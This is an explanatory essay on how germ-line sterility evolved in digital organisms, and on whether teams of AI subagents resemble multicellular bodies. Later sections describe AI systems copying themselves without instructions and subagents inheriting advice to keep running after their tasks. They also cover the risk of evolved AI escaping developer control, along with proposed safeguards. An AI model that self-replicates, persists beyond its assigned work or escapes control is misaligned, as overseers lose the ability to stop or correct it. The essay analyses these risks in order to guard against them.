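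Any cell could become sterile by executing a single instruction. Much like a human skin cell, a sterile cell could still divide within its collective, but its daughters were sterile too.

The ancestral cells performed only NOT, the one harmless function. Each time a cell performed any of the other eight, every instruction in its genome had a small chance of mutating. The researchers tried six values for that chance, from zero to 0.075, with 30 runs at each.

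Without damage, sterile cells never became common. They were most common at a damage level of 0.00075, where they made up 71.6% of cells on average and did 99% of the damaging work. The average sterile cell performed about 64 damaging functions, compared with fewer than one for the average fertile cell. Sterile cells were less common at the two highest damage levels.

An intermediate level worked best because it let a cell do useful work for a while before breaking down. In a genome of 100 instructions, one performance at 0.00075 has about a 7% chance of causing a mutation. At 0.075, one performance changes seven or eight instructions on average, so cells that tried the damaging functions destroyed themselves, and collectives never began to divide the work.

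### Specialized work came before sterility

Goldsby and colleagues traced the ancestry of the collectives that evolved at the 0.00075 level. In all 30 runs, some cells began to do much more of the damaging work than others while every cell was still fertile, and the cells that did more of it became sterile only later.

Confining the damaging work to some cells helped the collective, and so did making those cells sterile. Suppose a collective has 25 fertile cells and its founder is picked from them at random. If all 25 share the work, any founder may be damaged, but if 15 do all of it, the founder has a 40% chance of being undamaged. Once those 15 are sterile, the founder always comes from the ten undamaged cells.

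To test this sequence, the researchers removed the benefit of the first step. Whenever a fertile cell did damaging work, the software applied the damage to whichever fertile cell had the lightest load so far. Concentrating the work in a few cells no longer protected the rest, and only 6.4% of cells became sterile.

All the cells in a collective started with nearly the same genome, so they needed some cue to take different roles. The researchers separately disabled the instructions for reading messages and for sensing position, then measured how fast the collective earned resources. Messages from neighbours mattered in 29 of the 30 runs, and position mattered in 12.

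Sterility also let collectives perform functions that they rarely performed without it. In a harsher version of the experiment, some functions caused much more damage than others. Sterile workers evolved in 27 of 30 runs, and in 24 of those 27 the collectives performed the most damaging function. When the researchers made sterility impossible, collectives performed that function in only 3 of 30 runs. This resembles tradeoff breaking, since the collective did damaging work while keeping its genome intact. However, collectives with sterile workers aged faster. Late in life they earned resources at 18% of their early rate, compared with 40% for collectives that could not evolve sterility.

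### Did the cells lose fitness?

*A Fool to Do Your Dirty Work?* (Chase, 2014), a summary published alongside the study in the same journal, describes the origin of a germ line as the point where the fitness of cells and of the organism "become decoupled". Goldsby and colleagues did not test for this decoupling. They measured workloads, rates of earning and numbers of sterile cells, but not the growth rate of cells over the full life cycle.

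In one experiment, they took populations that had evolved sterile workers and disabled the sterility instruction in some of the cells, producing the digital version of a non-differentiating mutant. These mutants at first became more common, because a worker that remains fertile can still be picked as a founder. They then died out, while lineages that still made sterile workers survived, because the collectives the mutants founded passed on more damage. The mutants would have seemed fitter than normal cells if counted early and less fit if counted later, which is the same effect of timescale that Bourrat and colleagues describe.

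No collective can exceed 25 cells, so whole-life-cycle fitness must be the same at both levels in the long run. A sterile cell's counterfactual fitness is zero only because the sterility instruction prevents it from founding anything.

The rules also made sterility cheaper than it usually is in nature. A collective released one founder at a time, however many fertile cells it had, so making most of its cells sterile cost it no offspring directly. Zhang, Libby and colleagues (2026), in *The fitness costs of reproductive specialization scale inversely with organismal size*, calculate the cost for organisms in which every germ cell founds a new organism and the soma then dies. If N is the number of cells and p the share that are germ cells, soma reduces the long-run growth rate by the fraction

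−ln p / ln N

With 10% germ cells, the reduction is 50% for an organism of 100 cells but only 17% for one of a million cells, because a larger organism goes through more cell divisions between one loss of soma and the next. For 25 cells of which 28% are fertile, as in the Avida experiment, it would be about 39%. With a reduction that large, sterile workers would have had to bring a much larger benefit to evolve. The formula covers the full cycle, which the measures in the digital experiments do not, but it leaves out the benefits of soma.

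### Cells that form their own groups

Goldsby's software set each collective's boundaries and when it reproduced. In *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*, Moreno and Ofria (2021) gave the cells more control over both. Up to 3,600 cells lived on a single grid. A cell that had saved enough resource could place a daughter on a neighbouring square, killing any cell already there. The daughter either kept its parent's group label or received a new one and started a new group. Cells could recognize group labels, send messages to one another and share resources.

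The researchers ran four versions of this world 40 times each. Groups had either one level or two (small groups nested inside larger ones). Resources either favoured medium-sized groups or reached all cells equally.

In all four versions, cells in the interior of a group reproduced less than cells at its edge, and cells gave more to members of their group than to unrelated neighbours. This happened even where the group brought in no extra resources, probably because an interior cell can reproduce only by killing a relative, while a cell at the edge can replace a stranger. Interior cells resemble paper wasp helpers more than *Volvox* somatic cells, because they were not permanently sterile.

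Two of the evolved strains also used an instruction that kills the cell that executes it. A trait can spread by chance or alongside a useful one, so the researchers tested whether self-destruction helped. They replaced the instruction with one that does nothing, put ten cells of the altered strain and ten of the original on a fresh grid, and recorded which had more cells at the end. They repeated this 20 times for each strain. They also made the altered cells die at random, at rates matching those of the original strain.

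| | Strain A | Strain B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths due to self-destruction | 2% | 15% |
| Original's wins against cells that never self-destruct | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Original's wins against cells that die at random, at the rate of the strain grown alone | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Original's wins against cells that die at random, at the rate of the population it came from | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

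Self-destruction was therefore useful, and its timing or location mattered. The results do not show what the deaths accomplished, but they may have passed on resources, since the simulation lets a dying cell leave its resources to chosen neighbours. The same kind of test did not find a benefit for every trait. One strain formed string-shaped groups but won only 6 of 20 contests against a version without that trait.

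These contests come closer than anything in the Avida study to measuring member fitness over the full life cycle. Moreno and Ofria counted every cell of each strain, whether it was born inside a group or founded a new one. The contests lasted about three or four generations of groups, and cells with the program for self-destruction did better than cells without it. The cells that died could not reproduce again, but their lineage gained. Moreno and Ofria did not count groups in the same contests, so the results can't show whether fitness at the two levels diverged.

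In *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024), Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria later described ten distinct body forms in the same system. Several grew asymmetrically and had separate life stages.

### When selection never acts on the group

Both experiments met three conditions: cells inherited variation in their programs, success depended on how a cell affected its relatives, and cells faced a tradeoff, either between working and keeping a clean genome or between reproducing and sparing a neighbour. *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization* (Takata, Maruyama and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when success does not depend on how a member affects its relatives.

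The researchers evolved a small neural network that steered a simulated agent towards pheromone, the kind of chemical ants use to mark trails. They selected networks only by how much pheromone an agent collected by itself. Every ten generations, they put 1,024 agents with copies of the best network in one space, where each agent laid its own trail. The group's score was the average amount its members collected, and it did not affect which networks survived.

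In the run that the paper describes in detail, the group's score peaked at around generation 500 and then fell to about its level at generation 100. A lone agent's score stayed high throughout. Takata and colleagues suggest that the networks kept changing at random in ways that affected a group but not a lone agent. That explanation fits, because selection could not remove changes that harmed only groups.

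The paper's claim that over-optimizing individuals "almost always" makes groups less effective is stronger than its results support. Across ten runs, group scores varied widely among groups whose members scored equally well alone.

This divergence between the two scores is not fitness decoupling in Michod's sense. The member's score held steady while the group's fell, and no group left offspring, so the group's score measured performance rather than fitness. The scores also came from different environments, because a lone agent followed trails that the researchers had placed, while a group followed its own trails.

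### Newer programs and language-model agents

Recent experiments have started from random code instead of a working ancestor. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026), random 32-byte programs evolved the ability to copy themselves and to solve mathematical problems at the same time. The pressure to solve problems made their copying code more compact, which left room for code to solve them.

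In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) let programs steal energy from each other, but a fifth of whatever a program took was lost. The 16,384 programs met in pairs, spent energy on every instruction, and reproduced by overwriting their partner. They evolved to steal very little, even when they met partners at random. When some places had more energy than others, populations that interacted locally stayed complex, while well-mixed ones collapsed into simpler programs. This is cooperation only in a narrow sense, because a program that does not steal still erases its partner to reproduce, and no program helps another reproduce.

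Agents that run on large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, have also evolved by selection. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents used the same model and differed only in their system prompt, the instructions given to a model before a task. New agents with altered copies of successful agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt.

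Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in ten runs of a market that fined wrong answers. It fell from 37% to 10% in ten runs of a market that charged agents for every unit of text they produced, because prompts that discouraged written reasoning saved money. Without selection, accuracy drifted from 38% to 67%, a change that could be due to chance. The agents never learned the market's rules, so selection among prompts, rather than the agents' strategy, caused the fall. But selection acted on single agents, which did not interact, and the design had no groups that could reproduce.

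Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put agents into groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Language models wrote strategies for games in which selfish choices benefit the individual but harm everyone. Simulated users then tended to copy more successful users' model and attitude (selfish or collective). In larger groups, selfish strategies took over. The groups formed anew each generation and left no offspring groups, so selection had little opportunity to favour agents that gave something up for their group.

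Reproduction alone is not enough either. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents in a grid world where they could gather energy, share it, attack one another and reproduce. The agents reproduced without being told to, but they all started with the same prompt and had no inherited differences for selection to act on. Their behaviour probably came from the models' training text.

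None of these studies produced an agent type that stopped copying itself while its group left more copies. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) proposes groups of language-model agents as a new medium for such research, with prompts and memory files as the inherited material. It cites the Avida experiment as the earlier model of a transition. A comparable test could extend the market experiment so that whole groups go bankrupt or multiply, each new group grows from one agent's prompt, and a mutation can prevent an agent from founding new groups.

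## Whether AI subagents export fitness

AI developers already build teams in which a lead agent divides a task among subagents. Each subagent is a separate run of an AI model, and the run usually ends when its part of the task is done. Such a team slightly resembles a *Volvox* colony, since most members work for the whole and leave nothing that obviously counts as offspring. Whether the subagents have exported fitness depends on what reproduction would mean for a run of a model, and on whether they ever had any fitness to give up.

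### How developers use subagents

*Building agents* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes subagents as agents with their own instructions, tools and context window (the text a model can consider at one time). It recommends them for checking work, for giving parts of a system different permissions, and for parallel tasks that need fresh context windows. The system can discard these windows when the tasks finish.

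The work often outlasts the runs that produced it. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. The job took nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 125 per agent.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team, in which one lead and 999 helpers, all running an early version of the same model, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. The researchers supplied 60 statements to prove, told the lead to divide up the work, and told the helpers to expect assignments. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database, and they added finished proofs to a shared code store. They produced about two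 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), an average of two million each.

### What would count as an offspring?

Cell division both copies a cell's genes and produces a new working cell. For a language model, these are separate events. A developer can copy the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, without running the model. Someone can start a new run without copying the weights, and a run can pass on what it has learned without doing either.

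| Possible offspring | Who makes it | Does it pass on differences between subagents? |
|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same model | A lead agent, a user or a program | Only if the new instructions include them |
| A copy of the weights | Usually the developer | No, if the subagents all use the same weights |
| A reused prompt or memory file | A lead agent, a user or the developer | Yes |
| A successor model trained on the output | The developer | Partly, mixed with those of many other runs |

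Another run of the same model is a weak candidate for an agent's offspring. If a lead agent starts 50 helpers, they resemble it because they use the same weights, and they would resemble it just as closely if a person had started them.

Copying the weights is more like cell division, because the copy can survive the loss of the original. But developers base the number of copies on demand for the model as a whole. A helper that proves ten statements does no more to get its own weights copied than to get those of a helper that proves none copied, because both have the same weights.

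Two subagents with the same weights can still leave behind different prompts and memory files. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) also lists tools, code and adapters (small add-on sets of weights) among the things an agent system could pass on.

The hardest case is a successor model. Developers may train it partly on what earlier models produced, and it usually resembles them. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, calls this kind of change "persistence without descent". Retraining lets a system keep improvements it has acquired, much as Lamarck thought organisms pass on traits acquired during life, but Rainey does not count it as reproduction. One could reasonably disagree and call each new version an offspring of the last, but no particular subagent would be its parent, because the training data come from many runs.

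The right unit to count therefore depends on what is being compared. Counting copies of the weights shows which of two models is spreading. Subagents that run the same model have the same weights, so one could outdo another only through its prompts, memories and similar files.

### Four tests on the Fermat team

A *Volvox* somatic cell descends from free-living cells that reproduced, but the Fermat helpers have no comparable ancestors from which propagation could have fallen. Martin lists a command line, a file editor, proof software, a code store and a database among their tools, but nothing for starting more agents. Earlier Claude models did not spread by copying themselves either. If another run counts as an offspring, propagation has risen, because an earlier proof of the same theorem used only dozens of agents.

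A developer could take an agent that starts its own subagents and remove that ability whenever it works as a helper. The number of runs it started would drop to zero, but the developer could restore the ability just by changing the settings.

Counterfactual fitness (f2) is used to check whether a member's stand-alone ability falls as the team improves. The Fermat helpers had the same weights as the lead, and the same model can also work alone. In several companies' systems, Anthropic found that a single agent with "skills", instructions that it loads when needed, often did better work than a team of subagents. It was also often faster and cheaper.

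The two Fermat projects suggest that members and teams have improved together. The earlier one took 11 days, with a researcher directing the agents. It also relied on a platform, Prove2Me, which Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* says helped many agents work in parallel. The team of 1,000 ran a newer model and worked without the platform or the researcher's direction. But it was also much larger and started with 47 smaller results that the earlier project had proved, so the comparison cannot show how much the better model contributed.

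A cleaner test would give successive versions of a helper the same tasks to do alone, with the same tools and computing budget, and compare their scores with the team's. Even a drop in the solo scores would be a loss of ability, not fitness, because an agent that cannot copy itself has a counterfactual fitness of zero regardless of its ability.

All 1,000 agents used the same weights, so their relatedness is effectively 1. A sterile cell gives up offspring, and its relatives' reproduction makes up for the loss. When a helper's run ends, its lineage loses nothing, because the weights remain on the developer's servers and future runs depend on demand. In Hamilton's rule, *r* is 1 and *c* is close to zero, so any benefit to the team is enough to favour ending the run. This makes the arrangement stable, but it isn't fitness export, because the helper sacrifices no fitness.

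Some teams of subagents combine different models instead of copies of one. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* quotes the technology researcher Eric Drexler on systems that start dozens of specialized models on demand for short-lived tasks. Ending one run still doesn't reduce its model's fitness. However, if developers stop choosing that model, it will lose runs in every system that used it, so the competition is between models.

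**Do later subagents inherit the differences?** Agents with identical weights still behave differently because they have different tasks and notes, and because models usually choose their words partly at random. In the Fermat team, any agent could read notes in the database, so a good idea could spread to the whole team at once instead of passing from parent to offspring. The 47 earlier results are the clearest case of something passing from one project to the next, but they are mathematical facts and don't affect how many runs or successors a particular agent gets.

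Some systems come closer to real inheritance. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, memory, skills and subagents during one continuous run. If it improves the instructions for a type of subagent, every later subagent of that type can benefit.

### Organs, tools and specialists

In Michod's account, traits that reduced a cell's own reproduction spread because they helped the group. The Fermat helpers' limits did not arise this way, because nobody started with helpers that copied themselves and then selected those that did so less. Hearts do not reproduce either, but they did not evolve from free-living hearts that gave up reproduction. On this view, a subagent resembles an organ or a tool, and it is a mistake to ask what fitness it has exported.

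*Instrumental succession* (2026) argues more broadly that analogies between AI systems and organisms can mislead, because evolution shaped human minds to serve reproduction, whereas people engineered AI systems. The comparison with tools also fits research on teams of agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents can work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but currently struggle to deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals.

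Selection by designers could also explain why a limit on subagents persists. Designers try several arrangements and keep the ones that work, so the limit could survive because it makes systems cheaper or more reliable. But this would not show that subagents had given anything up unless some of the earlier designs had let them propagate.

The case that subagents export fitness is stronger if they are true specialists and people copy or drop the whole system. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the agent system OpenClaw combines specialized components and can therefore do jobs that none of them could do alone.

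A biologist would want further evidence, of the kind in this example. Suppose a product contains three small models, one to search, one to write and one to check the result. The searcher was once a general model that thousands of people downloaded by itself. Each new version was more useful inside the product and less useful alone, until nobody downloaded it separately. Customers also install more copies of the product versions they like, and the other versions disappear.

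In this case, the searcher's independent propagation and stand-alone ability have both fallen, and new versions of the product inherit the changes. The searcher would then export fitness, but only in the counterfactual sense that Michod now defends. Fitness would still not be literally transferred. If every copy of the product contains one searcher, searchers inside products multiply at the same rate as the products, just as cells and colonies multiply at the same rate over a full life cycle.

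Anthropic describes companies that have instead merged specialist subagents back into a single agent, including one whose dozen specialists had made its service slow and inconsistent. Much of the structure in such designs did work that "the model no longer needed done for it". Merging is easy when specialists differ only in their instructions and tools. It would be harder if they had separately trained weights, so specialists of that kind are the better place to look for subagents that have become locked into a team.

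### Engineered microbes as an intermediate case

Yeast and *E. coli* with engineered sterile cells fall between *Volvox* and a team of subagents. People designed the limit on reproduction, but the cells' ancestors divided freely and their descendants inherit mutations.

| | *Volvox* somatic cell | Engineered *E. coli* producer | Helper in the Fermat team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did propagation fall from a higher level? | Yes, through natural selection | Yes, because engineers limited it | No |
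| Is it less able to reproduce alone than its ancestors were? | Yes | Yes, in the antibiotic | No, neither could |
| Is it a clone of the other members? | Yes, apart from new mutations | Yes, apart from the switch and new mutations | Yes, they share the same weights |
| Can descendants inherit a change that removes the limit? | Yes, a broken *regA* gene | Yes, a broken switch | Not through the weights during a run |

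Selection can later act on a limit that people designed, as it did in the *E. coli* when mutants that escaped the limit spread. So we have good reason to doubt that a designed limit began as fitness export, but we can't assume it will last just because people designed it.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argue that AI systems may soon meet all the conditions for evolution by natural selection. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans decide which systems reproduce, from an ecosystem scenario, in which systems copy themselves in an open environment and the ones that copy themselves best spread.

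In their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, the three researchers propose to "gate replication", so that AI systems could not multiply without human permission. They also propose to treat variants of models as genetic material and to change selection pressures to discourage deception and loss of control. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that they want control over replication to be centralized and complete because imperfect control favours variants that escape it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

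They think even breeding is risky. Farmers have mostly selected animals for traits such as milk yield, which do not help an animal escape the farmer's control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI escape its developers' control.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had argued in *The Selfish Machine* that AI would be dangerous in this way if it reproduced without human supervision. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies to Müller and his co-authors that today's systems remain domesticated. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves, but Boudry points out that the agents' success depends mainly on coding tests that humans chose. He also argues that many users with different preferences amount to many breeders, and that chess programs have become far stronger than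 any human without becoming harder to control.

The comparison with chess is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas many agents can run commands and use other software. Boudry is right that humans set the tests for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but human control over selection helps only if people know what they are rewarding. Engineers also set the conditions in the *E. coli* experiment, and those conditions still rewarded the mutants. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) similarly write in *Reply to Boudry* that testers can observe only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

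The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and he expects that some will eventually escape or that someone will release them deliberately. He thinks defenders could contain them, as they contain computer viruses, but Müller and his co-authors do not want to rely on that.

### Humans and AI as one individual

Several other proposals concern humans combined with AI rather than teams of subagents. In 2025 Paul Rainey, whose group studies the *Pseudomonas* mats, and Michael Hochberg suggested that humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), humans might provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*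 notes that Rainey and Hochberg mainly compare this to the origin of complex cells, which began when two microbes merged.

Rainey has since described a different way for a new individual to arise. In an autogenic transition, a lineage produces a new component itself, and that component then becomes part of what parents pass on to their offspring. He considers three routes for AI:

- **AI that persists without reproducing** changes which humans do well. He places current language models here.
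- **AI that reproduces independently** forms its own lineages, which become partners of human ones.
- **AI that children inherit** becomes part of human development. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey had imagined AI passing from parents' devices to those of their offspring.

Only the last two could produce a new individual, because only they allow the combination of human and AI to reproduce. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper sets out conditions for such a transition but does not predict one.

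The idea suits subagents better than the idea of a merger does, since an AI system can produce its subagents itself, though Rainey does not apply it to them. It also shows that fitness export may not explain every transition. AI that children inherited could become part of a new individual without ever having reproduced independently, so it would have no fitness to export. Humans would have more to lose, and Rainey compares their possible position with that of mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of complex cells, which descend from free-living bacteria and have lost most of their genes.

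His most relevant example for subagents is a business. Businesses compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. If AI systems stored a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, someone could copy them to a new site and hire people to work with them. Schönfeldt develops this idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. Organizations of humans and AI agents would produce similar offspring organizations, and those that failed to acquire enough resources could not replicate. The analysis is theoretical, and Schönfeldt calls its results preliminary.

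Unlike the Fermat team, such a business would reproduce as a whole. Suppose its agents could also copy themselves, using computing power that the business needed for other work. Businesses whose agents copied themselves less might then open more branches, and selection among businesses could favour less copying. A fall in agents' own copying while the number of branches rose would be an observation of decoupling, but nobody has reported one.

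A team can also be highly capable without being an evolutionary individual. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses large groups of agents as one of four possible routes to AI that surpasses large organizations of humans. That route concerns what the group can do, not whether it leaves offspring. Conversely, *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) argues that a combination of humans and AI could evolve as one individual without having a single mind.

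### What would make self-limitation unstable

Subagents that stop when their work is done could become less common relative to those that keep running, but only if subagents differ in ways that later ones inherit and those that keep running leave more successors.

Suppose 1,000 subagents work in rounds, and each leaves a memory file for subagents in the next round. One file includes advice to keep running after the task is finished. The extra time lets subagents with this advice pass on 10% more copies of their file than the others. Files with the advice would outnumber the rest after 73 rounds. With a 50% advantage, this would take 18 rounds.

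Neither condition is enough alone. In the Fermat experiment, the software that ran the agents sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining and encouraged it to continue. This made the lead more persistent, but the encouragement came from outside and gave it no extra successors. Conversely, if helpers inherited different files but all left the same number of successors, the advice could become common only by chance. Müller and colleagues report that some current AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions, but the researchers do not attribute this to evolution. Copying threatens self-limitation when the copies differ in how readily they copy themselves and pass that difference on.

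Developers could use safeguards similar to those in multicellular bodies. Starting every helper from one approved file would work like a single-cell bottleneck, removing the differences that built up in the previous round. It would also remove useful lessons unless someone reviewed them and added them to the file. Keeping the file where helpers could not change it would resemble setting aside a germ line early in development.

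Rana and Singh propose more formal controls. Developers of high-impact agent systems would keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and adapters, and would be able to revoke any variant. Agents would not be allowed to deploy themselves without supervision or acquire cloud computing on their own. Rana and Singh want regulators to ask of each system, "Can this system become a lineage?"

These controls would have to cover training as well as memory files. A developer might prefer to train the next model on transcripts of long runs, since those may solve harder problems. If that model learned to keep running after its work was finished, every subagent would have the same tendency, so comparing subagents within a team would not reveal it. Resetting their memories would not remove it either. The developer would have to give the old and new models the same finished task and see which was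 more likely to stop.
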